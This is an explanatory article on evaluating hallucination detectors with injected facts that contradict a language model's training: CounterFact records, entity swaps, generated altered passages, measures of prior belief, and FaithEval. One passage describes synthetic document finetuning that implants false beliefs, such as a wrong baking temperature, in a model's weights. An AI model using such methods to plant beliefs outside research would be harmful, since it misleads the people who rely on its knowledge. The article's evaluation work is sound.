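# Testing hallucination detectors with altered facts that contradict what a language model believes

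## What an injected fact is and what it can test

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that their sources do not support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations and have built many detectors, which score or flag a model's answer as likely to be false or unsupported. Developers mostly evaluate detectors on quiz questions with settled answers. This works well enough for ordinary errors, but it rarely tests how detectors treat answers that are surprising and right, because the surprising answer to a quiz question is usually wrong. Tests with injected facts are meant to cover this case. A researcher gives a model a statement that contradicts what the model learned in training, treats the statement as true for the test, and measures whether a detector penalises answers that follow it.

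The number of steps it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n raised to some exponent, and IFLScience reported that most experts expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written paper that puts it at exactly 9/4, with a proof that a computer has checked in part. A detector based on prevailing opinion would have flagged that answer however good the proof was. Trusting every surprising paper is no better, since OpenAI had to withdraw three others in October over a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

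The November paper also contains a claim that nobody could settle when it appeared. The claim, an intermediate step in the paper, is a lower bound on the size of any circuit of logic gates that decides whether a list contains two identical items. The computer check of the main theorem does not fully cover this step, and in early December specialists still had to reconstruct and verify it, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reported. If a detector flags the claim, nobody can tell whether it has caught an error or penalised a discovery without knowing whether the claim is true.

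### Writing the evidence to get the label

An injected fact avoids this problem because the tester writes the evidence and so knows which answer it supports. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) set out the basic method in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took a question and a passage containing its answer, replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with a substitute, and graded against the substitute. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war in 1917, so "Taiwan" became the right answer to a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War. A model that still answered "Germany" was relying on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it had stored in its weights during training, rather than on the prompt.

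One example is a record about the French film actress Danielle Darrieux from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng, Bau and colleagues compiled for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In the record, which *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the true completion is "French" and the new one is "English".

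To test a detector this way, a researcher first asks the model the question without any evidence. Suppose the model answers "French" with high probability. This is the model's prior. The researcher then writes an altered passage, a text that supports the injected fact in place of the real one, such as a short biography in which Darrieux's mother tongue is English and she learns French for her films. With this passage in the prompt, the model may answer "English" (the faithful answer), "French" (the memory answer), or something else, such as "German". Longpre and colleagues found that such third answers made up a large share of their models' output.

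The researcher now runs the detector on the answers and, as a control, on the answer "French" paired with an unaltered biography. If, all else being equal, the detector flags "English" after the altered passage more often than "French" after the unaltered one, the difference is its conflict penalty.

The label holds only for a question that the altered passage settles. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) lists "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" as a rewording of the Darrieux prompt. A woman whose mother tongue is English could still come from a French-speaking town. If the passage says only that her mother tongue is English, it doesn't settle this question, and a tester who marks "French" wrong has mislabelled the answer.

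### Two meanings of "hallucination"

So far "right" has meant "supported by the passage", and a reader may well object that Darrieux's mother tongue was French. The objection is fair, and researchers have argued over versions of it for years. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a model's prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in open-ended question answering might accept it as true.

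Their solution is to define hallucination relative to a reference world, which can be a document, a database or the actual world. The evaluator has to name this world, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for conflicts, such as "the document overrides memory". An answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world under that policy. Claims that the reference world leaves undecided count as unknown. Liu and colleagues point out that evaluators who build the reference world themselves, for instance from a chess position, get their labels by construction and need no human annotators. An altered passage is a small reference world of this kind.

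In tests with injected facts, an answer's factuality is its agreement with the real world, and its faithfulness is its agreement with the supplied evidence. An answer can have one without the other, as two examples from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) show. In the first, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". The answer is factual but unfaithful, and Bang and colleagues class it as a hallucination. In the second, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false by the end of 2024, but it matches everything the model had access to, and Bang and colleagues do not class it as a hallucination.

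In the Darrieux test, the answer "English" is faithful to the injected fact but false in the real world, and "French" is the reverse. Which answer the detector should flag therefore depends on whether the tester wants it to check faithfulness or truth.

| Answer | Does the passage support it? | Is it true of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| "English" (faithful answer) | Detector should pass it | Detector should flag it |
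| "French" (memory answer) | Detector should flag it | Detector should pass it |
| "German" | Detector should flag it | Detector should flag it |

If the detector's task is to check whether the source supports an answer, flagging "English" is a false alarm and passing "French" is a miss. Flagging "English" is correct if the task is to check whether the answer is true in the world, and a tester who counts it as a mistake is only measuring the effect of an unclear instruction. "German" is a useful sanity check because a detector that passes it fails at both tasks.

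In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) based their labels on the first of these tasks. They tested LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's answers. They told each judge to grade against a reference answer, which they had sometimes swapped for a wrong one. In the Darrieux case, "English" would be correct if the reference were "English" and incorrect if it were "French", so an answer has a label only relative to a reference. Judges often rejected answers that matched a swapped reference, despite the instruction to grade against it.

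The wording of a judge's instructions can change the results substantially. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers to quiz questions for factual correctness, then gave the same answers to seven LLM judges under different prompts. One prompt told the judge to flag any claim that the reference answer did not support. Another told it to flag only claims that contradicted the reference or were specific and false. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers under the first prompt and 76 under the second, while Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 84 and 54. Most of these false alarms concerned true details missing from a short reference, which is a different problem from an injected fact. Still, they show that a count of "hallucinations" means little unless we know which rule the judge applied.

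The second rule can't be applied unchanged to altered passages either. It flags answers that contradict the reference, which rules out "French", and specific claims that are false, which rules out "English", so every possible answer would fail. The rule depends on the reference being correct, but an altered passage is deliberately false. A factuality check for injected facts therefore must not use the passage at all.

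Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, separate the two tasks in this way. Their judges look for factual contradictions without any source text and receive the source only when the task is to find conflicts with it. A judge that does well at one task may not do well at the other. gpt-6-luna had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated answers and on sound ones) of 78% on factual contradictions and 64% on conflicts with the source, while pplx had 79% and 83%. The two tasks used different datasets, which may explain some of the gap.

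Some detectors, such as scores computed from the model's probabilities or internal activations, have no prompt in which to state a criterion. If such a score rises for "English", the test has shown which of the two properties it tracks. That rise is a fault when checking whether a summary follows its source, but it might be useful for guarding against popular falsehoods.

### True by stipulation

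Papers and discussions of such tests sometimes describe the faithful answers as "known to be true". This phrase can mislead because the answers are stipulated truths, which the tester counts as true for the test whether or not they are true in the real world.

Stipulating that the evidence is correct gives a clean label, but it leaves out the question of whether the evidence is any good, which is most of the argument in a real dispute over a surprising claim. In the case of the circuit bound, everything depends on whether the proof is sound. The Darrieux test stipulates that the biography is sound, so a completely gullible detector that endorsed whatever the prompt supported, however absurd, would get a perfect score on support. The test can isolate a narrower failing, in which a detector marks an answer down because it clashes with a prior, even though the evidence is clear and the rules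 of the test put the evidence first. A detector with that failing would presumably also be a poor guide to real discoveries, but a detector without it would not necessarily be a good one. The test also doesn't measure how often surprising claims turn out to be true.

Injected facts may also be unrealistic. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that datasets of invented conflicts exaggerate how often models fail to follow the text they are given, and that such conflicts are rare in documents retrieved by a search system.

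Still, ordinary benchmarks may contain no conflicts, sometimes by design. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) sorts prompts by whether the answer lies in the supplied text, the model's parametric knowledge, both or neither, and calls prompts where text and memory contradict each other "counter-parametric". Its own dataset leaves these prompts out. It uses only Wikipedia facts whose references date from after 23 May 2024, too late for the models studied to have learned them, so any unsupported claim is plainly a hallucination. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but a high score on such data does not show how the detector behaves under conflict.

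### Three kinds of detector and two routes of injection

The detectors fall into three broad kinds, which differ in the information they use. LLM judges and grounding checkers read the answer, usually next to a source text. A grounding checker is a model, often a small one, trained to decide whether a text supports a claim. For both, the prior that matters is the detector's own, since the detector may be a different model from the one that gave the answer.

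Uncertainty signals include a low probability for the words the answering model chose and disagreement among several of its answers to the same question. They are based on the idea that a model that invents an answer will tend to invent a different one each time.

Truth probes are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Similar probes can look for unsupported text. The probe in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses the activations of a second, observing model at the full stop of the last sentence.

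Access to evidence makes a large difference in ordinary conditions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compares detectors on questions about scientists using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MiniCheck, a grounding checker that could consult the scientists' full profiles, scored 0.81 in one set-up and 0.99 in another. A probe called SAPLMA scored 0.66, and semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement among sampled answers, scored 0.53. An injected fact tests whether a checker keeps its advantage when the text it consults contradicts what it learned in training.

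The simpler way to supply the fact is to put it in the prompt, as with the Darrieux biography. A tester can also change the model's weights, either by editing them directly or by further training, so that the model stores the fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got the best results from synthetic document finetuning (SDF), training a model on many generated documents that all treat the injected fact as true. One of their models came to treat 450°F as the usual temperature for baking a cake, instead of the real 350°F. The model's activations for an injected fact often resembled those for genuine knowledge after SDF, but not after prompting, so a truth probe may classify the same sentence differently depending on how the fact was supplied.

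When a fact is injected by changing the model's weights, there is no passage for a grounding checker to consult. The label then depends only on what the tester declared true, which may not cover everything the model writes. *See the Unseen* (2024) shows text that GPT-J, an older open model, produced after an edit that made English Darrieux's mother tongue. In one sample, the model also described her as an American citizen and a lawyer. The edit specified neither, so a tester working only from the record of the edit has no label for those two claims.

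## Choosing and writing the altered facts

Testers can avoid many labelling problems by deciding exactly which fact to change before writing about it. The usual notation splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In the Darrieux example, the subject is Danielle Darrieux, the relation is "has the mother tongue" and the object is "French". The tester keeps the subject and the relation, replaces the object with a false one, writes a passage that supports it, checks the passage, and confirms that the model believed the original.

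An altered fact should use a relation that allows only one object at a time. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) draws its conflicts from six relations, including world capitals and company founders. A country nearly always has one capital, so a passage that names a new one contradicts the old one. But a passage that names another founder of a company may not contradict anything, because a company can have several founders.

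### CounterFact

CounterFact, the source of the Darrieux record, covers the first two steps. It has 21,919 records, each with a true object and a false one. Meng and colleagues took the true facts from ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021 to measure how consistently models answer reworded prompts. The subjects and objects are all entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and each relation has several hand-written templates that fit any subject. Meng and colleagues drew each false object at random, with weights, from the objects that ParaRel lists under the same relation. If the true object is the city where a university has its headquarters, the false one can therefore be another city, but not a person or a date.

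One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

| Part of the record | Gazi University example | What it tests after a model edit |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt with both objects | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in": Ankara (true), Glasgow (false) | Whether the model now prefers the false object |
| Two paraphrases | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Whether the change survives rewording |
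| Ten neighbouring prompts | The same question about the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and others that really are in Ankara | Whether other facts stay as they were |
| Generation prompts | "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" | Whether longer text fits the new fact |

Meng and colleagues built the dataset to test methods of editing models, in particular ROME, their method of storing a new fact by altering the weights of one layer. They wanted to distinguish a model that had learned the new fact from one that merely repeated a phrase. They chose false facts because a model may already assign a true one a high probability, which makes an edit look more effective than it is.

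CounterFact lacks several things that a test of detectors needs, most importantly evidence for the altered facts. Nothing in the record supports "Glasgow", so a grounding checker would have no text to check an answer against. The reference texts that come with the records are Wikipedia articles about other subjects, for which the new object is correct. Meng and colleagues used them only to compare their vocabulary with that of the edited model's writing. The prompts are also unfinished sentences, so the tester has to turn them into questions and write full answers for a judge to grade.

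Some records are too vague to label. In one, the false fact is that a man called Frank Jakobsen "plays pastoral". The Wikidata entry refers to pastoral music, but the prompts don't make this clear, and edited models wrote about landscapes and grazing livestock instead. A tester should drop a record like this because nobody could say which answers follow from it.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* introduces CounterFact+, a harder version of CounterFact that puts the false statement before each neighbouring prompt. For the Darrieux record, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right continuation is still "French". A side effect of editing motivated this change. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a model also gave Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace when the word "Louvre" came just before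 the question.

The plain neighbouring prompts had largely failed to reveal this problem. On those prompts, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME still gave the correct object a higher probability than the false one 76% of the time, but only 14% of the time when the false statement came first. CounterFact+ also includes a measure of how far the edit shifts the probabilities of all possible next words, because comparing only "Paris" with "Rome" would miss a jump in the probability of "Vatican".

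The result for the unedited GPT-2 XL matters more for a tester who puts facts in the prompt. A single false sentence about someone else shifted many of its answers towards the wrong object, and its score fell from 78% to 52%. A model that answers "English" about Darrieux may likewise have copied the last language it read, without using the evidence about her. The tester can check for this by asking about Montesquieu after the same passage. Current models are probably much less prone to such copying, but the check takes only one more question.

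### Random and plausible swaps

The choice of false object determines how absurd the new fact is and how strongly it conflicts with the model's knowledge. The tester can make a random swap, drawing the object from a pool of the same type, or a plausible swap, using a wrong answer that could have been right. Lee and colleagues made both kinds. For a question about the best goalkeeper, their random swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For the plausible swap, they asked GPT-5 for a wrong answer, and it gave Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

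How odd a random swap is depends on the pool of replacements. Longpre and colleagues matched replacements only by broad type, such as person, place or date, and one of their altered passages has the fashion designer Mary Quant guarding the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) examines an automatic swap that gave "Heartbreak Hotel" as the team the Lions played at Thanksgiving. CounterFact prevents mistakes like these by drawing replacements from the same relation, but it still allows Liberty Island to be in Scotland and the iPhone 5 to be a product of Iveco, an Italian truck maker.

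A random swap usually produces the stronger conflict, and Lee and colleagues' judges performed worse on it. But "Joyce John II" contradicts both the specific belief that the answer is Buffon and the general knowledge that goalkeepers are footballers. If a detector flags the answer, the tester can't tell which conflict caused it, and flagging a claim because it makes no sense is arguably good behaviour. A plausible swap, such as Lehmann for Buffon, isolates the specific belief. However, the model may have had no firm belief about which of the two was correct, in which case there is little conflict to measure.

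Plausibility also affects how many faithful answers the tester will get. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) compared plausible contradictions with implausible ones. If a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, then a passage that attributes them to Mars's gravity is plausible, and one that attributes them to a dance party is not. They told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The plausible contradictions were much harder for the model to ignore, which lowered its accuracy on that task but would help a tester who needs answers that follow the passage.

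If the budget allows, a tester can make both a random and a plausible swap for every question. A detector that has a large conflict penalty on random swaps and hardly any on plausible ones is mostly reacting to absurdity. Longpre and colleagues also tried more extreme swaps across types, such as replacing a number with a name. Their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions from its training set, and people judged only 16% of such passages fluent. A tester can learn little from these swaps about how a detector treats a surprising but sensible claim.

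The fame of the new object is another variable to record. Longpre and colleagues found that, on questions close to its training data, their model followed the passage more often when the substitute was a well-known person. In Lee and colleagues' study, judges did worse with famous substitutes such as Elizabeth II than with obscure ones. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but a tester who ignores fame could mistake its effect for that of plausibility.

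### Swapping a name or writing a new passage

The easiest way to get a passage is to alter an existing one. Longpre and colleagues automated their entity swaps with software that recognises named entities, and kept only the questions whose answer was a named entity. The swap has to cover every mention of the answer, because *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* reports that models tend to give the original answer when only some of the evidence has changed. The main advantage of an entity swap is that the altered passage keeps the original's length, style and structure, so a difference in the detector's scores is hard to attribute to differences in the writing.

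The drawback of swapping a name is that the surrounding text can still point to the original. In the passage about the First World War, "Taiwan" replaces "Germany", but the date of the declaration of war, 6 April 1917, still points to Germany. Longpre and colleagues had people grade 80 to 100 passages of each kind. With random swaps of the same type, the graders found 84% of the passages fluent and picked out the answer that the test counts as right in 82%, compared with 98% and 91% for unaltered passages.

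*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses these leftover clues to explain a disagreement between earlier studies. It reports that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time with Longpre and colleagues' swapped passages, while Xie and colleagues found that models followed fluent, specially written passages about 96% of the time. Leftover clues probably explain part of this gap, but some of it may come from the models, because Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, which is older than the models Xie and colleagues used.

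The alternative is to have a language model write the whole passage. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) describes a procedure that produced about 29,000 examples for $77.83, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. The examples were for training models to rely on supplied text, but the steps suit a test equally well:

1. Give GPT-4o a question with its correct answer and ask for a plausible wrong answer. If the correct answer is "true" or "false", simply reverse it.
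2. In the same session, ask for a passage of about 100 words, in the style of Wikipedia, that supports the wrong answer and never mentions the correct one.
3. In a fresh session, show GPT-4o the question, the passage and both answers. Ask which answer the passage directly supports, whether or not it is correct, and keep the example only if GPT-4o picks the wrong answer.

The pass rates were high, at 97.9% for free-form answers and 95.5% for true-or-false ones, but the check is easier to pass than it looks. In the published template the wrong answer is always option B, so a model that tends to choose B would let bad passages through. The template also has no option for a passage that supports neither answer or leaves the question open. A stricter check would shuffle the options, add a "neither" option, use a model from a different developer, and have a person read a sample.

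Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, used a similar method to write the evidence that CounterFact lacks. No real document says that Iveco made the iPhone 5, and they worried that human writers would introduce biases and inaccuracies. So they had ChatGPT write a Wikipedia-style paragraph for each false fact, asked it whether the paragraph matched the fact, and removed the failures by hand. The check was necessary partly because ChatGPT might decline to describe something seriously wrong, such as the United Kingdom being in Asia. Refusals remove the most absurd facts, so the remaining set is more plausible than the original. A tester who compares random with plausible swaps should therefore report how many of each kind the writing model refused.

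A bare statement can be more convincing than a full paragraph. Wu and colleagues also tested a method that puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples. With this method, Mistral 7B gave the new answer for 95% of the CounterFact facts when they were written as short statements and 75% when they were written as paragraphs. The relevant sentence may have been harder to find in the paragraphs, which contained more information.

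Generated passages are also less tightly controlled than entity swaps. If the altered biography of Darrieux comes from GPT-4o and the unaltered one from Wikipedia, they will differ in much more than her mother tongue. GPT-4o was also instructed to make its passages as convincing as possible, which makes this worse. The obvious remedy is to have the same model write both biographies from the same instructions, with only the object changed.

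The tester should name the same source in both biographies, or none. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that, when given conflicting information, all 13 models they tested preferred a claim with a named source to one without. The researchers also presented the facts as tables to remove differences in style.

Longpre and colleagues' alias swap is a useful control for the effect of editing the text itself. It replaces a name with another name for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", which leaves the fact unchanged. Their model still gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time, on questions it had answered correctly from the original passages. Without this control, a tester might have attributed all such errors to the conflict with the model's beliefs.

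### Invented entities as a control

Writing about people and places that don't exist also avoids a clash with memory. Schuster and colleagues started from NeoQA, a set of fictional entities that other researchers had made to test question answering. They took 373 entities, including people, buildings and products, and changed one attribute at a time. They shifted numbers such as budgets by up to 20%, and for attributes such as profession they had a language model suggest alternatives that fitted the entity. One author checked every alternative by hand, and the team removed any proper name that had its own English Wikipedia article. This produced 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions that differ in a single value.

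Schuster and colleagues used the pairs to study which sources models trust, but descriptions of fictional entities also make a good control for a test with injected facts. They add a middle condition between the altered and the unaltered passage, in which the model has no prior belief about the fact. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of faithful answers when the passage agrees with the model's prior belief, 15% when the entity is fictional and 25% when the passage contradicts that belief. The conflict penalty is 20 percentage points, but 10 of those points would arise for any unfamiliar fact, and only the other 10 come from the contradiction. Without the middle condition, a tester could not separate the two effects.

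The control isn't perfect, because a model that has never heard of a person may still guess a nationality from the name. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, used invented people such as "Udo König", and most readers would guess that he speaks German. The tester should therefore also ask about fictional entities without any passage, and drop those for which the model keeps giving the same answer. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* instead uses entities from a dataset called Alcuna, each of which combines properties of several real entities. These combinations are new, but the model may still have associations with their parts.

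### Measuring the prior

An altered passage creates a conflict only if the model believed the original fact, and a dataset's answer key can't show whether it did. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that their model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, which shows that the model could read the passage but not that it already knew the answer. Among the responses that gave either the original or the substituted answer, 27% gave the original when the answer had also appeared in the model's training questions, compared with 1.5% when it had not. In the second group, the model apparently remembered little that the altered passages could contradict.

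*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) found a similar difference with false examples in the prompt. For each model, the experimenters took 32 questions it had answered correctly and 32 it had got wrong, and put false answers to them in the prompt as examples. The false answers to questions the model had answered correctly caused most of the later drop in accuracy. A tester who mixes known and unknown facts will therefore underestimate the effect of contradicting what a model believes.

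CounterFact also doesn't guarantee that a model believes the true fact. Meng and colleagues intended the false objects to be less likely than the true ones, but before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false object the higher probability in 22.2% of their test records, and the larger GPT-J did so in 16.3%. Current models know far more, but testers still need to measure which records each one knows.

The basic way to measure a model's belief is to ask a closed-book question, meaning one without any passage. The answer to a single question may depend on its wording, so Sun and colleagues counted a belief only if the model gave the same answer to every rewording and also rejected the alternative. They avoided relying on a single yes-or-no question ("Is Darrieux's mother tongue French?") because models tend to agree with whatever the user asserts. They note that their filter reduces this tendency without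 eliminating it, and they treat the beliefs that pass as a lower bound on what the model believes. CounterFact's paraphrases make the rewordings easy to produce.

This procedure shows what the model believes but not how strongly. If the model's probabilities are available, a simple measure of strength is the gap between the two objects:

gap = ln P(French | question) − ln P(English | question)

If the model gives "French" a probability of 0.9 and "English" 0.02, the gap is ln 45, or about 3.8. A gap of zero means the model gives both answers the same probability, and a negative gap means it already gave the injected fact the higher one. The tester should average the gap over several wordings. Long names need care because a name's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a name with more parts tends to score lower for that reason alone.

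Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, but the tester can ask the same question many times with random sampling and count how often the model answers "French". If it does so 48 times out of 50, the prior is strong. A single answer without random sampling isn't enough, because a model that barely prefers "French" would give the same answer as one that is certain.

Du and colleagues developed measures that use the whole range of possible answers. Their persuasion score measures how far a passage *c* changes the model's answers *a* to a question *q*:

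persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ P(a | c, q) ln [ P(a | c, q) / P(a | q) ]

The score is zero if the passage doesn't change the model's probabilities. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that the model gives "English" a probability of 0.9 after reading the passage. If it gave "English" 0.1 beforehand, the score is about 1.76. If it gave both answers 0.5, the score is about 0.37. The score measures how much the passage changed the model's belief, which the final answer alone doesn't show.

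The average persuasion score over many passages gives the question's susceptibility, or how easily context can change the model's answer to it. Du and colleagues computed both scores for questions on 122 topics, half of them about real entities and half about invented ones. In one model they examined closely, questions about familiar entities were less susceptible. Rewording had little effect on the scores for yes-or-no questions and a larger effect for open ones. They attributed this to prompts like "The capital of Slovenia is" allowing more continuations than a direct question does. A tester should therefore measure the prior with the same form of question the test will use.

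When it isn't practical to get probabilities or repeated samples, the subject's popularity is a rough substitute. Jeripity Venkata sorted 450 questions by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects and tested five recent models. Each model first gave its own answer and then saw a sentence that contradicted it. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the contradiction about 85% of the time for the least-viewed third of subjects and 54% of the time for the most-viewed third. In all five models, the odds of accepting it fell by 31% to 40% each time page views rose by a factor of about 2.7. The number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, a proxy for how settled the facts are, did not predict whether models accepted the contradiction. Jeripity Venkata notes that the facts tested were mostly stable, such as the director of a film, and that edit counts may matter more for facts that change.

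### Whose prior, and for how long

When the detector is a judge or a grounding checker, the tester has to ask it the closed-book questions, because its own prior is the one that matters. If a small judge has no prior about Darrieux, its accepting "English" doesn't show that it handles conflict well, but a tester who checked only the answering model's prior would conclude that it does. The answering model's prior may not matter at all, since the tester can write the faithful answers in advance, as Lee and colleagues did. For an uncertainty signal, the prior that matters is that of the model whose probabilities or repeated answers the signal uses.

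Choosing altered facts is harder when a test compares several detectors. Lee and colleagues kept only the swapped answers that all thirteen of their judges considered wrong. All the judges then face a conflict on the same questions, but the test leaves out any fact that even one of them doesn't know. Choosing separate questions for each detector avoids this, but then the detectors are compared on different material. Lee and colleagues also tested a useful reverse case. Where a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, they made the judge's answer the reference, so that the swap agreed with what the judge already believed. If accuracy recovers in this condition, as it did for their judges, the conflict caused the earlier drop in accuracy, not the swapping itself.

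Keeping only questions whose answers the model knows favors famous subjects, because models mostly know facts that appeared often in their training data. A conflict penalty measured on these questions may therefore apply only to famous subjects, for which the model's priors are strongest. The tester can at least report the penalty separately for different strengths of prior, and match the fictional and unaltered controls to the altered passages in length and topic.

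The "true" objects can also go out of date. Wu and colleagues searched a September 2023 copy of Wikidata for facts whose object had changed since April 2021. One of their examples replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, but Sunak left office in 2024. If a tester relies on an old record, a newer model may have learned an object that is neither the "true" one nor the false one, and then even the unaltered passage will contradict its prior. Wikidata gives start and end dates for many facts, so a tester can remove relations that change often, such as heads of government, and keep more stable ones, such as mother tongues and film directors.

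Another problem is that the model may have been trained on published altered facts. CounterFact has been public since 2022. Meng and colleagues' paper prints the whole Gazi University record, and several later papers on model editing use Darrieux's false mother tongue, English, as an example. A model trained on these papers may recognise the pairing of Darrieux with English as a test item, or give "English" slightly more probability than it otherwise would. A tester can check for this by comparing the model's closed-book probabilities for the published false objects with those for other false objects from the same relation. If the published objects are consistently more likely, the tester can keep the subjects, draw new objects, write new passages, and leave them unpublished until the test is over.

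## Supplying the fact in the prompt and labelling the answers

After writing the altered passage, the tester needs answers for the detector to score. The tester can put the passage in the prompt and collect the model's answers, or write answers such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English" and give them to the detector as if a model had produced them.

### Generated or prewritten answers

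Some detectors need generated answers. Semantic entropy, for example, compares several answers that a model gives to one question, so a tester cannot compute it from a single handwritten sentence. The drawback of using generated answers is that the model may answer "French" from memory, leaving the tester with no faithful answer to that question. This tends to happen where the prior is strongest, which is also where one would expect the largest conflict penalty.

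With prewritten answers, every question gets a faithful answer, a memory answer and a third answer in identical wording, so the set is balanced. This is usually the better choice for LLM judges and grounding checkers, which only read text.

Prewritten answers are less suitable for detectors that use the answering model's probabilities or activations, because the model didn't choose the words. A tester can still run a prewritten answer through the model and measure the probability of each word. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, compared pairs of candidate answers this way, and the results correlated highly with what the models wrote when they answered freely. But if the model would have answered "French", a low probability for "English" mostly shows that it would not have given that answer, not how confident it is when it does follow a passage. A truth probe may also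 respond differently to a sentence the model reads than to one it writes.

Generated answers are also most reliable when the passage states the answer outright. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models premises such as "excessive rain makes deserts expand" and asked questions such as whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. To answer yes, a model has to accept the premise and combine it with what it knows about cacti. GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) got at least 90% of such questions right when the premise agreed with their prior knowledge, but close to 50%, the chance rate for yes-or-no questions, when it contradicted that knowledge. Newer models may well do better, but the labels are also less reliable for such questions, since someone could accept the premise and still think that heavy rain would rot the cacti,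 so it is safer to ask for the injected fact itself.

### FaithEval

Testers don't have to write every passage themselves. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, published 4,900 questions with passages, divided into three tasks:

| Task | Questions | Example | Expected answer | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | Did more Dallas commuters carpool or take transit in 2009? The passage has these figures only for 2015. | "unknown" | 59.7% |
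| Inconsistent | 1,500 | What is the tiger in *Life of Pi* called? One document has Richard Parker, another William Shakespeare. | "conflict" | 93.2% |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | Why does a tree branch float? The passage describes wood as magnetic. | "Wood is magnetic" | 47.5% |

Only the counterfactual task injects facts the way this test does. Ming and colleagues built the other two tasks from ten existing question-answering datasets. For one, a language model removed the evidence for the answer, and for the other, it wrote a second document that supported a different answer. Human annotators checked the results.

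The counterfactual task used multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren from the ARC-Challenge dataset. For each question, one wrong option was chosen at random as the new answer, and GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked that the passage supported the new answer and no other.

Ming and colleagues checked the passages by searching for the words of the answer rather than having people read every one. This check is weak because a passage can contain the right words without supporting the answer. The complete answer phrase appeared in only 68.9% of the passages, although models' accuracy dropped by about as much on that subset. People who used the passages to answer a sample of the questions got 95% right, which is a better reason to trust the passages.

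The prompt told models to use only the information in the passage, and a response counted as correct if it mentioned the expected answer. Under this rule, a response such as "the passage claims that wood is magnetic, but it floats because it is buoyant" could count as correct.

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from September 2024. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage, but when given a passage that contradicted the correct answer, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the other two tasks, scoring 62.1% on unanswerable questions and 94.4% on inconsistent ones, while Phi-3-medium scored 7.4% and 4.0%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. Instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer "conflict" when sources disagreed lowered its accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

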